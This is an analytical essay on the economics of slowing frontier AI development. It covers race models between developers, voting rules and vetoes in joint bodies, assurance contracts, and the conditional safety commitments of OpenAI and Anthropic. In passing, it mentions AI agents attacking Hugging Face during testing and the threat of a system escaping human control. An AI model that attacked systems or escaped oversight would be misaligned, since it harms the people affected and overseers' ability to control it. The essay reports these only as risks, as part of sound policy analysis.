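Pacing in this model eliminates the leader's advantage. The follower always races while it is behind, which adds no risk as long as it stays below the frontier. The leader may race a little further, then pauses or moves along the threshold until the follower draws level. Once tied, both firms wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance at speed g.

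In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower starts with 0.10. If both follow the pacing strategy, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the follower never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting for the follower and then resuming racing, or 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only 1.5%, but a leader that cares only about profit would still race.

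This fits poorly with Amodei's hope of slowing down without sacrificing commercial advantage, and with American efforts to keep China behind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, a follower would have little reason to stop before it caught up. A leader might still prefer to keep its lead if it distrusted what the follower would do with equal capability. That concern doesn't arise in the model, where a rival can take profits but cannot attack.

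If safety starts too far behind, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime. A leader that postpones its slowdown may therefore no longer have a reason to slow down later.

### A worked example

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, let r = 0.30 a year, α − β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, and let the hazard be a constant h whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Two tied firms start at the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year.

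If both pace, they advance at half speed and their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 a year. At a discount rate of 0.30, each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10) = 5. If both race, profits grow by 0.20 a year, but the chance h that they will end is added to the discount rate, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.30 − 0.20 + h) = 1/(0.10 + h).

Racing and pacing are worth the same to each firm at h = 0.10 a year, which means about a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year. At h = 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 and both firms prefer it, although everyone else faces a yearly risk of almost 5%. At h = 0.15, racing is worth 4 and both prefer pacing.

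This calculation only ranks two outcomes that the firms would have to reach together. Predicting what each firm would do by itself requires the paper's cutoffs, the upper of which depends on α as well as on the difference between α and β. With α = 0.50 and β = 0.30, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. The lower cutoff equals the break-even point because a firm can always secure the racing payoff by racing. At any hazard between 0.10 and 0.25, the firms may still race even though both would earn more if both paced.

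Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, they would fall to 0.05 and 0.125, and racing at all times would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, but in practice one developer might raise it by publishing safety research that everyone can use, and so change its rivals' incentives without their consent. However, when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

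### Hidden capabilities and mistrust

So far each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A firm can then exceed the pace without its rival noticing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, and it keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing too.

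The length of the delay matters only between the two cutoffs, where pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower cutoff pacing fails anyway, and above the upper one it can last however long the delay is. With the invented numbers, the paper's formula allows a delay of up to about 22 months at a hazard of 0.15, but only about 4 months at 0.11. Firms that gain little from pacing need to see each other's work much sooner. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting on models before release.

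In this version, a model creates risk only after deployment. This is a serious simplification; agents attacked Hugging Face while they were still being tested. Hidden work can be a way to cheat, and it can also be dangerous in itself.

Mistrust can keep two firms racing even if both are willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, a firm that stops cannot start again, finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

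A modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

Other models cast doubt on the idea that greater danger encourages restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which rational actors race, because the winner takes nearly everything and the follower can expect very little. The models differ mostly in what they assume second place is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) expresses this with a number, W, where a player that wins safely gets 1 and a player that loses safely gets 1 − W. For companies, W currently looks well below 1, because those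 behind the leader still have customers. Trump and Bessent would put it close to 1 for countries.

### More than two developers

Two-firm models leave out a third developer that continues after the other two slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also give both firms the same profit function and a threshold they can see, whereas real developers disagree about what is safe. *Racing to Ruin* includes one result for any number of firms. If everyone sees each stop immediately and knows that the others are rational, the firms stop one after another at a certain level of capability, because the last one left would also prefer to stop. This result fails if even one developer would never stop.

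In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers who share a risk that follows the sum rule. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Going faster adds to the shared risk, but arriving earlier improves the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. When all three race, they spend half their computing power on this research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes that figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. A common rule chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff cuts the probability to 6%.

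If one developer alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the probability falls from 75% to 57%. That drop of 18 percentage points is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three developers. Gan's hazard figures imply that about 14 of those points come from the developer's own restraint. The other 4 come from its rivals, which respond by cutting their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power.

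The rivals' response is the less reliable part. Gan shows that rivals may speed up in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is small compared with what each developer earns anyway. The main example lies exactly on the boundary between the two responses. Gan also set the racing speed in advance and fitted the strength of competition to match it, so the 27% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

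In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, if two firms are tied and only one slows down, the risk does not fall, because it depends on the capability of the firm that keeps racing. Which model fits better depends on the danger. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that each developer adds its own risk of accidents. But if the main danger is that the first system above some level of capability will escape human control, the risk depends only on the most advanced developer.

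In Gan's main calculations, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four, because each developer is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals who could take the prize. These calculations assume that adding a developer does not by itself increase the total hazard when all move at the same speed. Under the opposite assumption, total risk still rises with the number of developers in the cases Gan calculated, although each may race less hard.

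### How large a voluntary group can become

An agreement that no outside party can enforce has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members do better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found in two models that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can achieve little more than no cooperation would.

Suppose there are ten developers. A developer that slows down loses 5, but its slowdown gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. No developer slows down alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If three slow down together, each gains 6 and loses 5. All three stay in the group, because if one left, the other two would gain only 4 each and would leave too. A fourth developer would not join, because it gets 6 outside the group and would get only 8 − 5 = 3 inside it. The group stops at three, although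 each developer would get 15 if all ten slowed down.

If each slowdown is instead worth only 0.6 to every developer, developers gain from slowing together only if at least nine do it, so the group that forms includes almost all ten. But even if all ten slowed, each would gain only 1, which fits a general tendency for large groups to hold together when there is little to gain. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation also depends on the problem, so three can be too many for one problem and 200 a small number for another.

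This result applies only partly to AI. Barrett's outsiders benefit because the others continue to restrain themselves. At the frontier, one racing developer can remove that benefit for everyone, including itself, so it has less reason to free-ride than a polluter does. But it also takes customers from the developers that slowed down, an incentive the example leaves out.

The number of parties still matters. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites a successful treaty on North Pacific fur seals that involved four countries. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A pact among the three American companies would have about as many parties as the fur seal treaty. An agreement that required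 every Chinese developer to consent separately would be much harder to hold together, unless Beijing made the commitment for all of them.

### How long the leaders can wait

The leading developers can delay more capable systems by pausing, even if a developer behind them refuses to join. The delay lasts only about as long as that developer takes to catch up. Suppose the most advanced developer that refuses is six months behind, meaning that its best model matches what the leaders had six months earlier. If it advances as fast as they did, it catches up six months into the pause. If the pause continued after that, the leaders would fall behind without delaying the most capable systems any further.

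The leaders would not delay the frontier any longer by slowing down than by stopping. At half speed, they would stay ahead for 12 months but make six months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the frontier ends up six months behind where it would have been.

How long some developers can pause depends on the most advanced developer that refuses to join. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best public model in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index of model intelligence. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused without Meta, they would have less time before a competitor caught up than their lead over Chinese companies suggests. Persuading Meta to join would allow a longer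 pause even if no Chinese company took part.

Most recent estimates put Chinese AI developers four to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

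Government testers reached similar figures earlier in the year. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

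The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that Chinese models trailed US ones by 3% on one benchmark, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the benchmark rise.

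The lag is also an imperfect measure of how long a pause could last. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). Several Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on this. If the agencies are right, the followers would have less to copy during a pause and would need longer to catch up. Public models may also misrepresent the gap, because developers on both sides have unreleased models. For misuse, the relevant lag is that of models anyone can download, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

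Even a nine-month pause would be shorter than the additional year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Whether it would be long enough also depends on how far the leaders have already got ahead of safety work. If safety work advances at half the speed of racing developers, as in the worked example, a six-month pause makes up for six months of racing beyond the threshold. If the leaders have raced beyond it for longer than that, the holdout would need to slow down too.

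The leaders could not be sure of the full six months either. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and had fallen to ninth by mid-September. The lag grew quickly and could also shrink quickly, so they would have to keep measuring it throughout the pause.

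## Voting rules and ways round a veto

Developers that set up a joint body must decide how many members have to agree before it can act. The strictest rule is unanimity, which requires every member to vote yes. Consensus is slightly looser because a proposal passes if nobody objects, so a member who dislikes it can let it through by staying silent. A qualified majority is a fixed share well above half, such as five members out of six, and a simple majority is anything over half.

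### What the threshold changes

Suppose a body has six members, and each approves a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all six must approve, the proposal passes with probability 0.9^6 ≈ 0.53. If five approvals are enough, it passes with probability of about 0.89, because there is an additional 6 × 0.9^5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35 chance that exactly five approve. The table adds two harder cases.

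| Approvals needed | Each member approves with probability 0.9 | One member always refuses, the rest approve with probability 0.9 | Each member approves with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six (unanimity) | 53% | 0% | 0.07% |
| Five (qualified majority) | 89% | 59% | 1% |
| Four (simple majority) | 98% | 92% | 7% |

One determined opponent blocks every proposal under unanimity but makes little difference under a simple majority. With a lower threshold, however, proposals that most members are likely to oppose pass more often, as the last column shows.

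The chance of passing by consensus falls between those in the first two rows if some members who would not vote yes also would not object. If half of such members stay silent, each member objects with probability 0.05, and the proposal passes 0.95^6 ≈ 74% of the time.

Members do not decide independently. The OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states from North America to Central Asia, takes nearly all its decisions by consensus. If each state independently accepted a fixed text with probability 0.9, all 57 would accept it about once in 400 attempts. The organisation has still adopted many decisions, because diplomats reword a text until nobody objects. Much of the harm from requiring unanimity is therefore delay and weaker texts, which the percentages do not measure.

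### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, argue that a rational member would choose the voting rule with the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its wishes. They fall as a rule requires more approvals and reach zero under unanimity, because no member would consent to its own loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of approvals required.

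Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. If a group needs only four of its six members and one asks for too much, the others can turn to another member, but if it needs all six, each can hold out for the entire benefit of the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn members to gain the most from such bargaining, and they also count deals that fall through as a cost. For example, if a pause needs every developer's consent, the last to agree could demand an exemption for the model it is about to release.

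These invented figures illustrate the trade-off for one member of a body of six:

| Approvals needed | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Three | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Four | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Five | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Six | 0 | 16 | 16 |

This member does best with four approvals. If losing a vote hurt three times as much, perhaps because the body could delay products as well as set reporting forms, five approvals would be best, with a total of 14. If it hurt ten times as much, the member would want unanimity. If the member expected to lose 12 without a body, it would join under a rule of three, four or five approvals, but not under unanimity, because it would lose more than 12 through bargaining.

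Buchanan and Tullock see a simple majority as just one of many possible voting rules, with no special status. They also think a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they add that failing to act together is itself a loss when joint action would have removed a harm. A developer that can veto any proposal its rivals support can still be harmed by their accidents.

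Their argument assumes that members choose the rules before they know which side of later votes they will be on. They concede that it fails when members can already see who will form permanent coalitions. This is a serious problem for AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI can predict that a limit on the most capable models would bind them first, and a smaller company can predict that expensive tests would burden it more. Each would probably argue for the rule that suits it.

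### Why the most reluctant party matters most

The number of parties that must agree matters less than how far apart their wishes are. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. This includes members with a formal veto and parties the others cannot do without.

Suppose two developers are negotiating how long to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Without an agreement, neither has to wait. One would like 60 days and the other 90. Each accepts any wait that is closer to its ideal than no wait at all, so the first accepts anything below 120 days and the second anything below 180. They can therefore agree on any wait below 120 days.

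If a third developer that wants a 30-day wait must also agree, it accepts only waits below 60 days, which halves the range of waits that everyone accepts. A fourth that wants 75 days changes nothing, because it accepts every wait that the others accept. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, says that the others "absorb" such a player. A fifth that wants no wait at all leaves no wait that everyone accepts. An added veto player therefore either shrinks the range of possible changes or leaves it the same.

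Within that range, the party that makes the proposal has an advantage. Among the first three developers, the one that wants 90 days could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of just under 60 days, and the other two would accept. If the one that wants 30 days made the offer, the result would be 30 days. A developer that drafts a standard for others to accept or reject may gain more from drafting it than from having a vote.

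A holdout still makes agreement harder under majority voting. If one of six members always votes no, the four votes needed for a majority must come from the other five. Absences have a similar effect when the majority is calculated from the full membership. If a quarter of members are absent, a simple majority requires more than two-thirds of those present.

Tsebelis offers the European Union as evidence that the voting rule matters. Before the Single European Act took effect in 1987, member governments in practice decided unanimously. The act allowed them to pass many laws by qualified majority, and within five years they had adopted hundreds of measures and completed the single market. The new rule was probably not the only cause, since the governments also wanted a single market. All of them had to ratify the act, so any one of them could have blocked the move away from unanimity.

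Tsebelis does not regard obstacles to change as good or bad in themselves, because their value depends on what one thinks of the status quo. For AI, the status quo is continued development.

### Honest mistakes

Parties with no conflict of interest can still block a good plan or carry out a bad one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider agents who all want the common good but judge it imperfectly. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

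In their model, an initiative has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. When V is negative, each agent mistakenly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. The probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that releasing a certain model has a true value of −1, and that developers who are neither reckless nor greedy estimate this value with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would mistakenly release the model about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 65% with six.

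The same calculation, with the sign reversed, applies to agents who can each block an initiative. If a pause has a true value of +1 and any of six developers can block it, at least one mistakenly blocks it 65% of the time. Under a four-of-six vote, the same developers with the same errors would reject the good pause only about 5% of the time, and would approve a bad pause (value −1) less than 1% of the time.

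Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, by which agents act alone or spoil an initiative less often, until the bias toward doing so disappears. Agents can share their evidence before deciding, and they can allow for the chance that they are the outlier. A developer about to use a veto should ask how likely it is to be right if everyone else, with evidence of similar quality, has reached the opposite conclusion. In one numerical example, the best policy for two agents is to act only if they estimate the initiative's value to be above 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, four agents with vetoes should each use theirs only if they estimate the value to be below −1.

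Agents can also defer to a majority vote, but they must then decide who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, since it would influence the others without accepting the same sacrifice. They also worry that a vote among those able to act favours enthusiasts, because sceptics may have chosen not to develop the ability. For example, a vote among frontier developers would exclude the public and any company that refuses on principle to train frontier models.

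The model covers only honest mistakes. A company that blocks a pause because it would lose customers has made no mistake that a vote could correct, and majority voting would override its interests. Voting also helps less when developers share the same errors. If all six rely on the same misleading safety test, they will probably all be wrong.

People who follow the principle might also stay silent when they are right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought they should stay secret. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported him. This reply is incomplete because Ellsberg could not have asked the public without revealing the secret. An AI developer with confidential evidence of danger could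 face the same difficulty.

### When a veto is worth having

A veto can be valuable when it covers a dangerous action rather than a precaution. Suppose six developers vote on whether any of them may release a certain kind of model, and each judges wrongly 16% of the time, as before. Good and bad releases are equally common. A four-of-six rule gives the best average result until a bad release does about 28 times as much harm as a good release does good. A five-of-six rule is better between 28 and about 790 times, and giving each member a veto is best only above that. Such ratios would be extreme for ordinary software, but not for a model that might escape human control.

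Some developers may also join only if they have a veto. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity where a group could badly damage their property. They cite city zoning rules that may require near-consensus among neighbours before the board changes how an owner may use a plot. A developer that has spent billions on a model might likewise refuse to join a body that could shelve it by a bare majority.

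Consensus can also make commitments harder to disown. Zagorski (2022) points out in *A Contested Consensus Rule*, his study of the OSCE, that when a state tried to escape a commitment, the others reminded it that everything adopted by consensus bound everyone equally. Smaller states outside any alliance also value the leverage consensus gives them. These are reasons for them to stay in the OSCE, but they also explain why it can rarely act against a member.

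### Moving the decision to another body

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any decision that is not procedural. The United States and its allies wanted a way round the Soviet veto, and in 1950 the General Assembly passed *Uniting for peace* by 52 votes to 5. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a threat to peace when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or of a fixed number of Council members (originally any seven), and no permanent member can veto the request.

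The Uniting for Peace resolution allowed a majority blocked in the UN Security Council to act through the General Assembly. After Britain and France used their vetoes during the Suez crisis of 1956, the Assembly met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force. After Russia used its veto in February 2022, the Assembly condemned the invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5.

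The Assembly can only recommend measures, including armed force. It depends on some states to supply the soldiers and on others to let them in. The observation commission created by the resolution could enter a state's territory only with that state's consent. The peacekeepers sent to Egypt after Suez left in 1967 when Egypt told them to go, and the 2022 vote did not make Russia withdraw.

### Deciding without the objector

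Any state in the OSCE can block a decision by objecting. In 1983, when the organisation was still called the CSCE, Malta held up the closing document of a meeting in Madrid. Zagorski recounts that the other 34 states considered endorsing the text in separate statements, which would have put it into effect among them without formally breaking the consensus rule. Malta compromised that September. The plan may have pushed Malta to compromise because its refusal would no longer have stopped the others, though the sequence of events does not prove this.

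As Yugoslavia broke apart, the states in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) created a formal exception to consensus, now known as "consensus minus one". The CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992) allowed action without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. The states used the exception once, in 1992, to suspend Yugoslavia.

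The exception allowed only declarations and other political steps that apply outside the offending state's territory. Other states could use it to exclude Yugoslavia from meetings, but not to send anyone into the country or end the war. It also overrides only the offending state's objection, so a second state that sides with the offender can still block the decision.

Procedures that a minority can start have been more useful to the OSCE. Under its Moscow mechanism, one state with the support of five others can send investigators to examine human rights in another state, which has a duty to cooperate. Zagorski writes that states used such procedures often and effectively in the early 1990s, but cooperation later declined. Turkmenistan refused to cooperate in 2002, and Belarus refused in 2011. He concludes that weakening the consensus rule would not by itself strengthen the organisation. He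 would rather expand its independent institutions, such as its election monitors, which can act without a vote on each case. However, the member states still control these institutions' budgets and have to agree before the institutions can grow.

### Reversing the default

Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a dispute could block the adoption of the ruling against it. The WTO, founded in 1995, kept consensus as the normal rule for its Dispute Settlement Body (Article 2.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding), but Article 16.4 reverses the rule for reports by the panels that hear disputes. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call reverse consensus, a report stands unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Rejection therefore requires the winning country's agreement, so the loser could no longer block the ruling.

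The change stopped losing countries from blocking rulings but did not give the WTO power over national laws. A country that lost could keep the offending measure, and the WTO could then authorise the winner to raise tariffs in return. A small country's retaliation against a large one may be largely symbolic.

Reverse consensus did not apply to appointments to the Appellate Body, the panel of judges that heard appeals. These still needed ordinary consensus, and the United States blocked them because it believed the judges were exceeding their mandate, a complaint that administrations of both parties had made. The body ceased to function on 11 December 2019, according to Zhou, in *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system*. Any losing country could then block a ruling again by appealing to a body with no judges, which left the ruling unresolved.

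### Rebuilding the institution among the willing

Some WTO members responded by creating their own appeals system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It took effect on 30 April 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*. Participants promise in advance to use arbitrators in place of the missing judges. They did not need American consent because Article 25 of the existing rules already lets countries in a dispute agree to arbitration.

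The arrangement has grown without the United States. It began with 19 participants, including rivals such as China and the European Union. Japan joined in 2023 and the United Kingdom in 2025, when the British government saw "no immediate prospect of the impasse being resolved", according to *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025). It had 34 participants by March 2026, based on the signatures on the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025) puts the participants' share of world trade at 59.5%.

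The interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes (MPIA) applies only to disputes between participants, according to EU Reporter's *Interim appeal arrangement for #WTO disputes becomes effective*. If a participant wins a case against the United States, the United States can still block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the appeal. The participants also cannot restore the old system, because that requires a consensus they lack. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years.

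Countries can set up an appeals process without the country that is blocking it, because any two participants benefit from the process whatever a third country does. Developers could share warnings on similar terms, but a limit on how fast frontier AI advances would not work this way, because its benefit depends on what developers outside the agreement do.

### What a majority could bind AI companies to do

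An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several frontier developers founded in 2023, could write a majority rule into its statutes. The rule would bind only members that had accepted it in advance and would find it expensive to leave. For example, a member that considered only money would leave if a vote to delay training would cost it $5 billion in business, while leaving would cost it $1 billion in reputation and lost access to shared research.

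In the example of six members, each with a 0.9 chance of approving, the five-of-six rule raised the success rate from 53% to 89%. All of the extra successes come from votes in which one member is outvoted. If the outvoted member always leaves and the plan needs all six developers, those plans fail and the success rate stays at 53%. If the plan works with five, the rate is still 89%. Majority voting is therefore most useful for actions that still work if a member leaves, such as common rules for reporting incidents.

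Members will obey majority decisions on more demanding matters only if they value membership more than the freedom to ignore a vote. The New York clearing house achieved this by controlling access to the settlement system. AI companies might sign contracts with financial penalties, or governments might award public contracts only to members. Either would give a company more reason to obey a vote it had lost, but also more reason to examine the voting rule before joining and to demand a veto over whatever could hurt it most.

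Developers could reduce this conflict by using different rules for different decisions. A minority could be allowed to start an inquiry, as in the OSCE. As in the WTO, members could agree that a model that fails a safety test stays on hold unless most of them vote to release it. Blocking a decision today lets development continue, but under this rule it would keep the model on hold.

A right to impose a hold would also need a threshold. If each of six members independently made a mistaken demand for a hold 10% of the time, letting any one member impose it would stop safe work 47% of the time. Requiring two members to agree would cut that to 11%. The body would still have to persuade each developer to accept the arrangement, even though that developer's next model might be the first to fail.

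## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A joint body that decides by majority needs members that can accept being outvoted. A developer that cannot accept this can still make a conditional commitment, which binds it only if a stated condition holds, often that its rivals do the same. An assurance contract combines such commitments into one agreement that binds nobody until a set number of parties have signed. If too few sign, the agreement lapses, so no signatory has to slow down alone.

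### How restraint spreads

Suppose six developers each decide whether to hold back based on how many of the others already are. A holds back even if nobody else does. B needs one other developer to hold back, C needs two, D three and E all five. F never holds back.

Developer A holds back first. B joins after seeing one developer hold back, C after seeing two, and D after seeing three. E would join only if it saw more than four, so restraint stops spreading there. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while another, made up of almost the same people, does not.

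A small change in A's attitude reverses this outcome. If A also holds back only when at least one other developer does, nobody moves first and all six race. A, B, C and D would each still hold back if the other three did, but each waits for somebody else to start. An assurance contract that takes effect once four developers sign would solve this problem. Even a pact between A and B would be enough, since C and D would then hold back without an agreement.

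The table shows how many developers end up holding back after various changes to the original example.

| Change | Deciding one at a time | Signing together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| A needs one other developer | 0 | 4 |
| A refuses | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses | 1 | 1 |
| D refuses | 3 | 3 |
| F joins if all five others do | 4 | 6 |

F's refusal keeps out only F and E. A refusal by B, which was easy to persuade, would keep out B, C and D. If A refuses, even a joint signing fails, because D has at most two co-signers and drops out, which leaves C with one and then B with none. A holdout therefore prevents further commitments when the next developer in line was counting on it, and losing a willing developer can do more damage than failing to persuade a stubborn one.

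The contract's drafter must choose the minimum number of signatures. If A needs one other developer to sign, a minimum of four works. A minimum of five fails because E signs only if F does, so four developers that were ready to hold back keep racing. With a minimum of three, the contract takes effect more easily but may invite free riding. If developers gain customers when their rivals slow down, each of the four might hope that the other three will sign without it. With a minimum of four, each knows that its refusal would cancel the contract.

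Real developers care about which competitors hold back, as well as how many. Amodei and Hassabis favour a pause if their competitors pause too. If all six developers in the example took this position and meant every competitor, nobody would move first. A joint signing would bring in all six, but a single refusal would release everyone. If they meant only their closest rivals, a contract could name those companies and leave out the rest. Competitors would also need to be sure that the law lets them sign, and a signature would not prove that anyone had slowed down.

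### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

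A follower's promise to help the leader instead of competing with it could change the leader's incentives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down loses its advantage. A leader that expected the follower's help could slow down without that loss. But OpenAI's Charter doesn't oblige the leader to slow down, and OpenAI's staff and computers might speed it up.

OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, whether it was ahead and how likely it was to succeed within two years. Judging in the rival's favour would mean giving up its own independent business. The promise would be no easier to apply if every developer made it. If each believed it was ahead, none would stop. If two developers each believed the other was ahead, each would stop its own project to assist the other's, which would also have stopped.

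The Charter's promise to step aside may no longer reflect OpenAI's policy. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) interprets the company's newer statement of principles as abandoning the promise, because the statement does not mention stepping aside for anyone. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is a forecast that does not specify what would trigger such a period, but it would cover a joint pause, which the Charter's clause would not. Altman did not withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI still had it on its website in August 2026.

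### Anthropic's three conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels, and its summary of that commitment did not mention rivals. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy as version 3, which separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

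An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
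| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

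Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which either could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one year, plausibly due in part to the automation of research. If better algorithms and more computing power normally increase effective computing power 9-fold in a year, it would have to increase about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year to meet the threshold.

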